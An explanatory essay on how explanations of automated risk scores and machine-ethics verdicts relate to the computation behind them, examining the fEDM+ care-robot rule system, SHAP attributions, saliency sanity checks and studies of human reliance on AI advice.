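# What explanations of automated ethical judgements and risk scores convey to the people who read them

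## Risk scores, explanations, and the difference between plausible and faithful

A risk score is a number or grade that a computer system gives a case to express how likely or how serious a bad outcome is. Judges in some courts see scores for the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals score patients for the chance that they will get worse. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines, have also proposed an ethical risk score, which is meant to express how much moral harm an action may do and usually combines facts about the case with value judgements. Many scoring systems attach a readable explanation to the score. Designers hope the explanation will help people trust the score when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, but it may only make the score more convincing in both cases.

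Suppose a care robot brings a patient her medicine on time, and the patient, a competent adult, refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again immediately. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) describes a system that advises the robot in this dilemma. In one run, the system puts the ethical risk at 63.1% and recommends trying again immediately. It also gives a readable explanation that traces the advice to ethical principles. The rule that leads from high risk to an immediate second attempt is labelled with beneficence (doing the patient good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm to her).

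A nurse who reads this output may first want to know what the number measures. Dyoub and Lisi (2024), in *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, define ethical risk as the potential for causing harm of any kind to humans, and for this patient they narrow it to harm to her physical health. The percentage is a kind of average over the conclusions of hand-written rules. It does not mean that 63 out of 100 such patients would come to harm. Some scores do describe frequencies like this. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, checked the confidence figures of an income-prediction model against actual outcomes and found a close match, so they could tell people that the model was right, say, eight times out of ten on similar individuals.

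What produced the number is a separate question, covering which ratings went in, which rules applied and how much each contributed. The nurse could learn all of that and still not know whether the number is accurate, meaning that patients in this state really run a high risk. She may also want to know whether acting on it is right. Dyoub and Lisi compared the system's advice with three sets of expectations, for a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. The clinician's set calls for an immediate second attempt once the risk reaches 60%, the board's only above 70% and the advocate's only above 80%. At 63.1%, the advice matches the clinician's expectations, but under the other two sets the robot should wait. An explanation of a score normally covers only what produced it, but a reader can easily take it as an answer to the other questions too.

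### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. Zhang and colleagues showed people one for the income model, with a bar for each attribute of the person. The bar was orange if the attribute pushed the prediction towards an income above $50,000 a year and blue if it pushed the other way. They computed the bars with the Shapley method, which the widely used tool SHAP is based on.

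A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For the care robot, it might read: "If the doctor had rated the illness as mild, the advice would have been to accept the refusal."

A rule trace lists the rules that a rule-based system applied to reach its output. The care robot's trace, for example, could show that medium severity and a bad mental state meant the risk was high, and that high risk meant the robot should try again now.

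A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. For example, if a chatbot advises the robot to insist and adds that a missed dose could be dangerous, the added reason is a self-explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates this account by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process went. This is one reason they doubt that self-explanation amounts to introspection.

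### Plausible and faithful

A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the system's output. A plausible explanation convinces readers, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers who work on language-processing systems to distinguish the two, complaining that many confused them or never said which one they were measuring. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes both definitions from their paper.

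An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an extra component trained to imitate explanations that people have written for similar decisions. Its text is plausible because it imitates people, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the model did. Zhang and colleagues mention an image classifier that treated snow as the sign of a husky. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful but not plausible, since nobody would accept snow as a reason for calling an animal a husky. The explanation is useful because this implausible reason exposes the classifier's flaw.

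Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor recognises its bad reasoning. Faithfulness does not depend on the reader, because it is a relation between the explanation and the computation. Readers cannot judge it from the explanation alone, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This makes a plausible but unfaithful explanation dangerous, and they suggest that in court it may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. If it does not, the judge may correct for factors that played no part in the score and overlook the ones that did.

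Few explanations are perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model's computation and loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases. They also want researchers to check designers' claims that a system is interpretable by construction.

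### Faithful explanations of wrong scores

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the score. A completely faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong score, because the score's correctness depends on how well the computation matches reality.

This can happen in two ways with the care robot. In the 2024 design, the robot rates the patient's mental state from conversation and from signs such as facial expression. If it mistakes tiredness for depression, the score may be too high, and a perfect rule trace will still correctly show that the rule for a bad mental state applied. The rules may also be incomplete. The first version of the rule base in *fEDM+* omitted the long-term consequences of going without the medicine, although all three sets of expectations included them. Dyoub and Lisi found the omission by comparing the rule base with those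 expectations, and then filled it. A rule trace from the first version would have been faithful, but it would not have revealed the gap, because a trace lists only the rules that applied.

A faithful explanation of a wrong score can still be useful. If a nurse has just had a cheerful conversation with a patient and sees "mental state: bad" in the trace, she has good reason to set the score aside. But she can do this only because she has information that the system lacks. A reader without such information learns how the system produced 63.1% but has no more reason to doubt it than before.

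An explanation of how a system reached a decision also differs from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is right. Dyoub and Lisi call the output of their explanation module a "justification". The principles it names are labels that people have attached to the rules, and they play no part in computing the risk or choosing the action. If a designer relabelled the high-risk rule, the explanation would change but the robot would behave exactly as before. The labels may well name good reasons for having the rule, but they are weak evidence that the decision is right in a particular case, since the same labels would appear if the robot had misread the patient.

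### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. Zhang and colleagues distinguish calibrating trust from raising it. Telling people that a system is highly accurate overall can make them accept more of its advice, but it may not help them recognize when the advice is bad.

Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes this usage along with some rival ways of counting. The same person can do both, in different cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore calls reliance appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

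Discrimination here means telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not unfair treatment. It is the share of correct outputs that a person accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Somebody who accepts everything or nothing scores zero, as does somebody who flips a coin, on average. Somebody who accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one scores 100 percentage points.

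An invented example shows why the measure matters. A system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 70 are right. A person who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer, because there are only two options.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 70 | 49 (70%) | 63 (90%) |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 70 (underreliance) | 21 (30%) | 7 (10%) |
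| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 30 (overreliance) | 15 (50%) | 24 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 30 | 15 (50%) | 6 (20%) |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 49 + 15 = 64 | 63 + 6 = 69 |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 10 points |

With explanations, the person accepts 14 more right recommendations and 9 more wrong ones. Because the system is right more often than not, accepting more of its recommendations raises accuracy by five decisions, even though the person's discrimination between right and wrong recommendations falls by half. This doesn't reflect well on the explanations, since a person who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading anything would have made 70 correct decisions, one more than the person given explanations.

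The same thing in symbols: let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the person accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones that the person accepts. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

discrimination = *a* − *b*

Accuracy depends on *p*, how often the system is right, but discrimination depends only on how the person responds to right and wrong advice. If the person's acceptance rates stay as they are in the table but the system is right only half the time, accuracy is 60% without explanations and 55% with them. The explanations look helpful when *p* is above 60% and harmful when it is below, although their effect on the reader is the same in both cases.

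*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows more generally that as people follow a larger share of a system's advice, their accuracy converges on the system's own. At lower shares, their accuracy can vary widely. If the system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations, they can reach 100% accuracy by overriding exactly the wrong ones, or fall to 33.3% by overriding only right ones. The share of advice people follow is therefore a poor measure of how well they choose which advice to follow.

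This problem has arisen in real experiments. Zhang and colleagues re-examined a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception with the help of a model. The model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Several kinds of added information, including explanations, improved people's decisions by making them more willing to accept the model's prediction, whether or not it was correct. Because the model was 36 points more accurate than unaided people, almost anything that increases acceptance will increase accuracy. Average accuracy can also stay the same when explanations help in some cases and harm in others. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of statements with an AI assistant that checked facts. Some ways of presenting the assistant's work helped most when its verdict was correct and did most harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy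 rose no higher than the baseline.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that if a person had already reached the same answer as the system, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on it. The studies in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) deal with this by recording each person's own decision first and looking only at cases where it differs from the system's. They then measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations in these cases that people switch to. The invented example above doesn't record a first decision, so its acceptance rates include both people who were persuaded and people who already agreed.

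Asking people how much they trust a system does not solve these problems, because a single rating covers right and wrong outputs together, whereas calibration concerns how trust differs between them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such ratings may be an unreliable guide to behaviour, and they measured trust by how often participants switched to the model's prediction. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that scores on a scale that included questions about trust correlated positively with both accuracy (0.26) and overreliance (0.22). Both correlations are modest, but they suggest that a high rating might come from somebody who uses the system well or from somebody who follows it even when it is wrong.

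An explanation can help users tell right outputs from wrong ones without being faithful, so researchers have to test for the two separately. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its outputs by highlighting the parts of a text that supposedly mattered. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any of its outputs.

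## What rule-based ethical decision systems show their users

A system built from hand-written rules should be among the easiest to explain faithfully, because anyone who has the rules and the inputs can repeat every step. The care robot's advice comes from such a system. Dyoub and Lisi presented the original version, fEDM (fuzzy ethical decision making), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025). In February 2026 they extended it to fEDM+, which names ethical principles as well as rules. In both papers, the designers demonstrate the system on the case of the patient who refuses her medicine, but neither paper reports a trial with patients or nurses.

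### From the patient's condition to the advice

The system starts with two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the patient's illness and one for how bad her mental state is. It sorts them into categories using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "medium severity" starts at 3, applies fully from 4 to 6 and ends at 7. A rating of 5 is then medium to degree 1, while a rating of 3.5 is medium to degree 0.5 and may also be low to some degree. A small change in a rating therefore shifts the result gradually, whereas a fixed cut-off could make it jump.

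Three risk rules turn the categories into a level of risk, and three action rules turn that level into advice. The last column lists the labels that fEDM+ added.

| Rule | Condition | Conclusion | Certainty factor | Principle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low severity, or medium severity with a good mental state | Low risk | 0.80 | Autonomy |
| 2 | High severity with a good mental state, or medium severity with an average one | Medium risk | 0.70 | Beneficence |
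| 3 | High severity with an average or bad mental state, or medium severity with a bad one | High risk | 0.90 | Nonmaleficence, beneficence |
| 4 | Low risk | Accept the refusal | 0.80 | Autonomy |
| 5 | High risk | Try again now | 0.90 | Beneficence, nonmaleficence |
| 6 | Medium risk | Try again later | 0.70 | Beneficence, autonomy |

A certainty factor expresses how strongly the experts believe in a rule. The system multiplies it by the degree of the rule's least satisfied condition to get the degree to which the conclusion holds. In one of the 2025 checks, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the mental state bad to degree 0.8. Rule 3 has a certainty factor of 0.9, so the risk is high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

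The risk percentage comes from a separate calculation. Together, the conclusions of the risk rules give each point *x* on the scale from 0% to 100% a degree of membership μ(*x*), and the system reports the centre of gravity:

risk = Σ μ(*x*) × *x* / Σ μ(*x*)

A risk of 63.1% can therefore be a blend of conclusions that point to different levels.

The verdict depends heavily on how the experts write the rules. In the risk module that Dyoub and Lisi published in 2024, medium severity with an average mental state meant a high risk. Under Rule 2 in the later version, the same combination means a medium risk, and the robot waits before it tries again. The two versions are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one sorted each rating into five categories instead of three. Still, a nurse could not tell from the rule traces which verdict to prefer.

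### How the principles get their scores

The original fEDM could already list the rules behind its advice. Dyoub and Lisi argue that this left the ethical reasons implicit, so fEDM+ adds up how strongly the rules with each label fired. For a principle *p* and a chosen action *a*,

Score(*p*, *a*) = Σ μ × CF

The sum runs over the rules that fired for that action and carry the label *p*. Here μ is each rule's activation, the degree to which its conditions hold, and CF is its certainty factor.

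Take a patient whose illness is fully severe and whose mental state is fully bad. Rule 3 fires with activation 1 and contributes 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If its output, high risk to degree 0.9, serves as the activation of Rule 5, then Rule 5 contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Both rules carry the labels beneficence and nonmaleficence, so each of these principles scores 1.71. Autonomy scores 0, and the robot tries again immediately. (One passage of the paper attaches principles only to the action rules. On that reading the two scores would be 0.81, and autonomy would still get 0.)

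Relabelling a rule can change such scores without changing the outcome, so they do not quantify "how much each ethical principle influenced the outcome", although the designers say they do. If somebody relabels Rule 5 "autonomy", beneficence and nonmaleficence drop to 0.9 each and autonomy rises to 0.81. The robot still tries again immediately, but the explanation now presents respect for the patient's own choice as a substantial reason for pressing her to change it.

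The rule trace reflects the computation more faithfully than the principle scores do. If Rule 5 is changed so that high risk leads to accepting the refusal, the advice for this patient changes. The trace is faithful as long as the software logs the rules it runs, and with only six rules, a reader can check that by hand. The activations and certainty factors in the principle scores also come from the computation, but the division among principles comes only from the labels.

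The designers' own checks would not catch the odd label. These checks look for principles not attached to any rule, duplicate rules, and rules with incompatible principles that can fire at the same time, and the relabelled rules pass all three.

Autonomy scores 0 when the system advises overriding the patient's refusal, even though the case is a dilemma because a competent adult has said no. Dyoub and Lisi themselves describe the robot's concern about diminishing her autonomy. The score is 0 partly because the formula counts only rules that fired for the chosen action, which excludes considerations against it. The risk calculation also leaves out autonomy, since the system has no input for how well the patient understands her situation or how firmly she refused. A nurse could easily read the 0 as a finding that autonomy is not at stake, when it only means that nobody put that label on Rules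 3 and 5.

The consistency check even favours this arrangement. It treats autonomy and nonmaleficence as incompatible, and the six rules pass because rules with these two labels never fire together with conflicting conclusions. But in a dilemma both principles apply and conflict, and an explanation of the robot's advice ought to show that.

### Comparing the rules with three stakeholders' expectations

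The designers validated the rules against three sets of expectations, each with its own rules, tolerance for risk and order of priority among the principles. The advocate's set puts autonomy first, the clinician's puts nonmaleficence first, and the board's puts beneficence first.

The comparison's most useful finding was that the six rules omitted long-term consequences. It also found nine stakeholder rules with no counterpart in the system. The formal checks had found no incompleteness in the same six rules. They look for broken connections between rules, so they cannot detect that a morally relevant fact is missing. Dyoub and Lisi had already found the omission of long-term consequences in 2025 by comparing the rules with a single set of expectations, so finding it did not require three stakeholders.

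The revised version adds long-term consequences as a third input, along with four new action rules that use it. The designers also changed the risk rules. A mildly ill patient in a bad mental state now has a medium risk, so the robot tries again later instead of accepting her refusal as before. Only the clinician's set contained such a rule.

The added rules also bring back the conflict that the consistency check is meant to detect. If a patient has a low risk of immediate harm but faces grave long-term consequences, Rule 4, labelled autonomy, leads to accepting her refusal, while one of the new rules, labelled nonmaleficence and beneficence, leads to trying again now. Together, these rules represent the dilemma much better, but the principle scores would cover only the principles behind the chosen action.

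The comparison also measured the stakeholders' disagreement about what to do at a risk of 63.1%. Dyoub and Lisi measure agreement with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and set a threshold for each stakeholder. For the clinician, the output scored 0.81, below the required 0.85 even though the action was the expected one. For each of the other two stakeholders, it scored 0.49, below their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80.

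The designers propose to improve agreement by adjusting certainty factors. They would raise the factor for Rule 5, which favours trying again now, from 0.9 to 0.95, and the factor for Rule 6, which favours trying again later, from 0.7 to 0.9. A certainty factor is meant to express how sure the experts are of a rule, but Rule 5's would rise only because the outputs then match expectations better, even if the experts were no surer of it. The adjustment would also change the explanation. For the patient who is fully severe and fully bad, beneficence and nonmaleficence would each rise from 1.71 to about 1.76, although nobody had changed their view of either principle.

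No adjustment can satisfy all three stakeholders at 63.1%, because the clinician's set accepts only an immediate attempt and the other two accept only a later one. Dyoub and Lisi say they aim to represent such disagreement instead of suppressing it. For that purpose, the original result, which shows the stakeholders' different verdicts side by side, is more useful to readers than a better similarity score.

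Another proposed adjustment shows how sensitive the results are to the certainty factors. When the illness is mild, the mental state good and the long-term consequences low, the advocate expects the robot to accept a refusal to a degree above 0.70. The designers calculate 0.64 and suggest raising Rule 1's certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.9, which gives 0.72. But they leave out the action rule's certainty factor of 0.88, which their own method requires. Including it gives 0.56 before the adjustment and 0.63 after, both below the advocate's threshold.

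The stakeholders' priorities among principles are much easier to satisfy. One validation measure tests whether the principle scores follow a stakeholder's order of priority, and it counts ties as following it. If the designers of the six-rule version only added "autonomy" to the labels of Rules 3 and 5, all three principles would score 1.71 in the fully severe case. The system would then satisfy the advocate, the clinician and the board on this measure, but the robot would still override the patient.

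### Traceability and calibrated trust

Dyoub and Lisi argue that tracing decisions to principles supports calibrated trust, because people can use the principles behind a decision to judge whether to accept or contest it. They report no user study, so this remains a hypothesis. Part of it can still be examined without one, by checking whether the scores differ between right and wrong advice.

When each rating falls fully into one category, there are nine combinations of severity and mental state. The six rules produce only three sets of scores for them:

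| Risk | Advice | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept the refusal | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | Try again later | 0.49 | 1.19 | 0 |
| High | Try again now | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

Each set of scores belongs to one piece of advice, so a nurse who knows the advice could fill in the scores herself. If a patient has an illness of medium severity and an average mental state, a robot that reads her correctly will try again later. If it mistakes her tiredness for depression, it will try again now and credit beneficence and nonmaleficence with 1.71 each, just as it would for a patient who really was in a bad state. The scores therefore don't help a reader tell the two cases apart. When ratings fall between categories, the scores do vary and give some information about how clearly the case fits the rules, but none about whether the robot got the ratings right.

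The scores could even do harm if people accept bad advice more readily when it comes with a high beneficence score. Experiments like those researchers have run on other moral advice could test whether people do this.

There is still a good case for the approach. Because the rules are few and open, someone who objects can point to the rule that seems wrong without rejecting the whole system. The designers were able to search the rules for any mention of long-term consequences and confirm that there was none, and anyone can redo the arithmetic for the advocate's case and find the neglected certainty factor. Both would be harder with a large neural network. The designers also translate the rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram that links each condition to the conclusions it leads to, and use it to check the rules for contradictions and circular reasoning.

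The labels are also useful as notes on why someone wrote a rule. A nurse who sees "nonmaleficence" on Rule 5 can ask whether pressing a frightened patient avoids harm. Dyoub and Lisi suggest that supervisors could monitor the principle scores over time to notice a drift towards particular principles, though for the six rules they could learn nearly as much by counting the robot's actions.

Most of these advantages go to people who can study the whole rule base, such as designers and auditors. Someone at the bedside sees one output at a time, and probably benefits most from the robot's rating of the patient's mental state, which she can check herself.

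### Systems in which autonomy counts towards the result

A related framework keeps autonomy in view by giving it a number of its own. *ff4ERA* (2025) takes up the same dilemma but scores physical harm, violation of autonomy and loss of trust separately. The autonomy risk depends on the patient's competence, the clarity of her refusal and the robot's insistence. Each score is the product of the risk level, a certainty factor and a weight for the importance of that kind of risk:

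| Risk | Level | Certainty factor | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78% | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25% | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65% | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

The weights come from experts' judgements of how much more important one risk is than another. For the demonstration, the designers assumed a single expert. A reader who sees the whole table can work out how much the scores depend on that expert's values. Physical harm scores nearly six times as high as loss of trust, but with equal weights the scores would be 16.4 and 11.4.

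A reader who sees only the final scores learns much less. A low score may mean that the possible harm is small, or that it is grave but the evidence for it is weak. The certainty factor in the autonomy score expresses confidence that the violation of autonomy is *low*, so greater confidence that autonomy is safe produces a higher reported autonomy risk.

The designers also tested how the scores respond to changes in the inputs. When they raised the patient's blood pressure or temperature, the score for physical harm rose. When they raised severity alone, the score first fell and then rose, which they attributed to overlapping categories. Few nurses would guess from a rule linking high severity to high harm that a somewhat worse illness could lower the score. In a broader analysis, the weights and certainty factors that experts had set influenced the results most, which is worth telling anyone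 who takes the score for a measurement of the patient.

The dilemma comes from MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented in 2005. As Dyoub and Lisi describe it, MedEthEx gives each duty a weight, adds up how well each possible action satisfies the duties and selects the action with the greatest sum. They object that the basis for the weights is unclear. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) adds that the system learns when one action takes precedence over another through inductive logic programming, a technique that derives general rules from examples.

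The Andersons' later system, GenEth (2014), also applies the same technique outside medicine. According to *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they expected ethical problems to be too difficult for a system's designers to understand, so they gave ethicists an interface for discussing cases. GenEth uses the ethicists' judgements to learn a principle for choosing between two actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that GenEth can explain a choice by stating how the two options compared on each ethical feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and then citing the learned principle that determined the choice.

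GenEth weighs autonomy against other quantities, so the preferred action may change if somebody rates a second attempt as a more serious violation of autonomy. An explanation that mentions autonomy therefore refers to a factor in the decision and can show that autonomy was outweighed, neither of which is true of fEDM+.

Such an explanation does not show whether the ethicists judged the original cases well or whether the present patient's ratings are right. To assess the machine's verdicts, the Andersons and a colleague have advocated an "ethical Turing test", which Dyoub and Lisi summarise. An ethicist faces the same dilemmas as the machine, and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. The test compares only the choices, so a machine could pass even if nobody had examined its explanations.

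## Tests of whether an explanation matches the computation

The care robot has only six rules, so anyone can check its explanations by hand. Most risk scores come from models with far too many parts for that, so researchers check the explanations by experiment. They change the model or its inputs and see whether the explanation fits what happens to the output. No users take part, so even a good result doesn't show whether the explanation would help anyone.

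### How SHAP divides a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. The rule divides a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages these changes over every possible order:

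share of input *i* = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S and *i*) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and *n* is the total number of inputs. *v*(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

Take an invented score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend:

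score = 10 + 8 × prior arrests − 0.5 × (age − 30)

A person aged 25 with 3 prior arrests scores 10 + 24 + 2.5 = 36.5. Suppose the comparison group averages 1 prior arrest and an age of 35, and the two inputs are statistically independent. With nothing known about the person, the expected score is the group's average, 15.5. Learning of the 3 arrests raises it by 16 to 31.5, and learning the person's age raises it by another 5 to 36.5. These amounts are the same in the opposite order, so the score splits into a baseline of 15.5, plus 16 for prior arrests and 5 for age.

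If the same person is compared with a group that has the same average age as before but averages 3 prior arrests, the baseline is 31.5, the share for age is still 5, and the share for prior arrests is 0. Neither the formula nor the score has changed. Both explanations are faithful, but a defendant who sees only the second may conclude that the arrests didn't matter, even though one fewer arrest would lower the score from 36.5 to 28.5.

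Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a score among the inputs meets three conditions. The baseline and the shares must add up to the score, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes *v* as given, so it does not settle which explanation is right. Whoever sets up the explanation chooses *v* by picking a comparison group and a way of handling unknown inputs.

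When inputs are correlated, a SHAP explanation depends on how it fills in unknown inputs. Suppose a risk score is 10 + 8 × prior arrests and ignores postcode. A defendant has 3 prior arrests, while people in his postcode average 2 and the whole group averages 1. One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs from the whole group, and it gives postcode 0 and arrests 16. Another version uses the known inputs to estimate the unknown ones. Knowing only the postcode then raises the expected score from 18 to 26, although the postcode adds nothing once the arrests are known. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed, so postcode gets 4 and arrests get 12. The first version describes the formula better. The second could alert an auditor that scores differ between postcodes, but a defendant who reads "postcode: +4" will think that the formula uses his address.

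Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many failures of attribution methods to choices like these, which users rarely see. They conclude that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A reader of a chart shown in court would need to know at least the comparison group.

Shares can also hide how inputs combine. Suppose the invented score gives 6 extra points to people under 30 with more than two arrests, and SHAP compares our defendant with a single person aged 35 with 1 arrest. The defendant's score is now 42.5, and the shares are 19 for arrests and 8 for age. SHAP has split the extra points equally between the two inputs, and the chart doesn't show that the defendant got them only for meeting both conditions.

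### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model's output should change if researchers destroy what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the highlighted images before and after. The other trained a new network on images whose labels had been shuffled. That network memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method highlights much the same areas for this network as for a properly trained one, it can't be explaining what the properly trained network learned about the images and their labels.

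Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their highlighting stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, and it resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained model. GradCAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the pixels' shares no longer matched the original. Someone judging the images by eye could easily have missed the difference.

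The failures depended partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. A likely reason is that when an image contains only one object, a method may highlight that object for almost any network, so similar saliency maps don't prove that the method ignores the model.

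Testing whether an explanation changes when the model's weights change can show that the explanation depends on the model, but not that it is correct. A SHAP chart with the sign of every contribution reversed would be wrong, but it would still pass because it would change with the weights.

### Disagreement between methods

Another way to look for errors is to explain the same output with several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case.

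One dataset described 4,937 defendants by seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes. The models had to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, had rated each defendant high or low. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about logistic regression, a much simpler model.

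Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. The invented score shows this for the 25-year-old with 3 arrests:

| Method | Prior arrests | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (change in score per arrest or per year) | 8 | −0.5 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 24 | −12.5 |
| SHAP, against a group averaging 1 arrest and age 35 | 16 | 5 |

Age has a negative sign in two rows and a positive one in the third. Both signs are correct, because each additional year lowers the score by half a point, and this person is ten years younger than the group, which raises his score by 5 points relative to theirs. Yet 19 of the 25 data scientists counted a difference in sign as disagreement. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.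 Someone who reasoned this way about the invented score would distrust a correct calculation.

With a complex model, some disagreement between explanation methods may come from errors, and comparing the methods does not show which one is wrong. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

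*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models so that explanation methods agree more. This makes it easier to choose a method, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model's computation, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### What readers can infer from the shares

A defendant may care more about what would change a risk score than about how SHAP divides it among the model's inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, SHAP's shares cannot guarantee a better answer about what would change the score than a random guess.

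Suppose two models each give a 25-year-old a score 5 points higher than a 35-year-old, and the two people differ only in age. Age then has a share of +5 in both models. But in the first model the score falls steadily with age, while in the second it rises until 28 and then falls. If the 25-year-old were a year older, the first model would produce a lower score and the second a higher one.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the comparison group's average. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Now suppose a reader uses the shares to decide between two descriptions of the model near the person's case, such as "the score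 rises with age" and "the score falls with age". Let *a* and *b* be the reader's chances of being right when the first and the second description are true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

A coin flip already reaches 1. The reason is that a flexible model can behave in any way near the person's case and still produce any given share, by behaving suitably elsewhere.

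The theorem does not apply to simple linear scores. A reader who knows that the invented score is linear can divide the 16 points by the difference of 2 arrests and find that each arrest adds 8 points. But with the group that averages 3 arrests, the calculation becomes 0 divided by 0, and even this reader learns nothing about the effect of an arrest.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on ordinary neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The researchers suggest instead running the model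 many times with changed inputs. For a single question, such as what the score would be with one fewer arrest, this can be quicker than computing SHAP and gives an exact answer.

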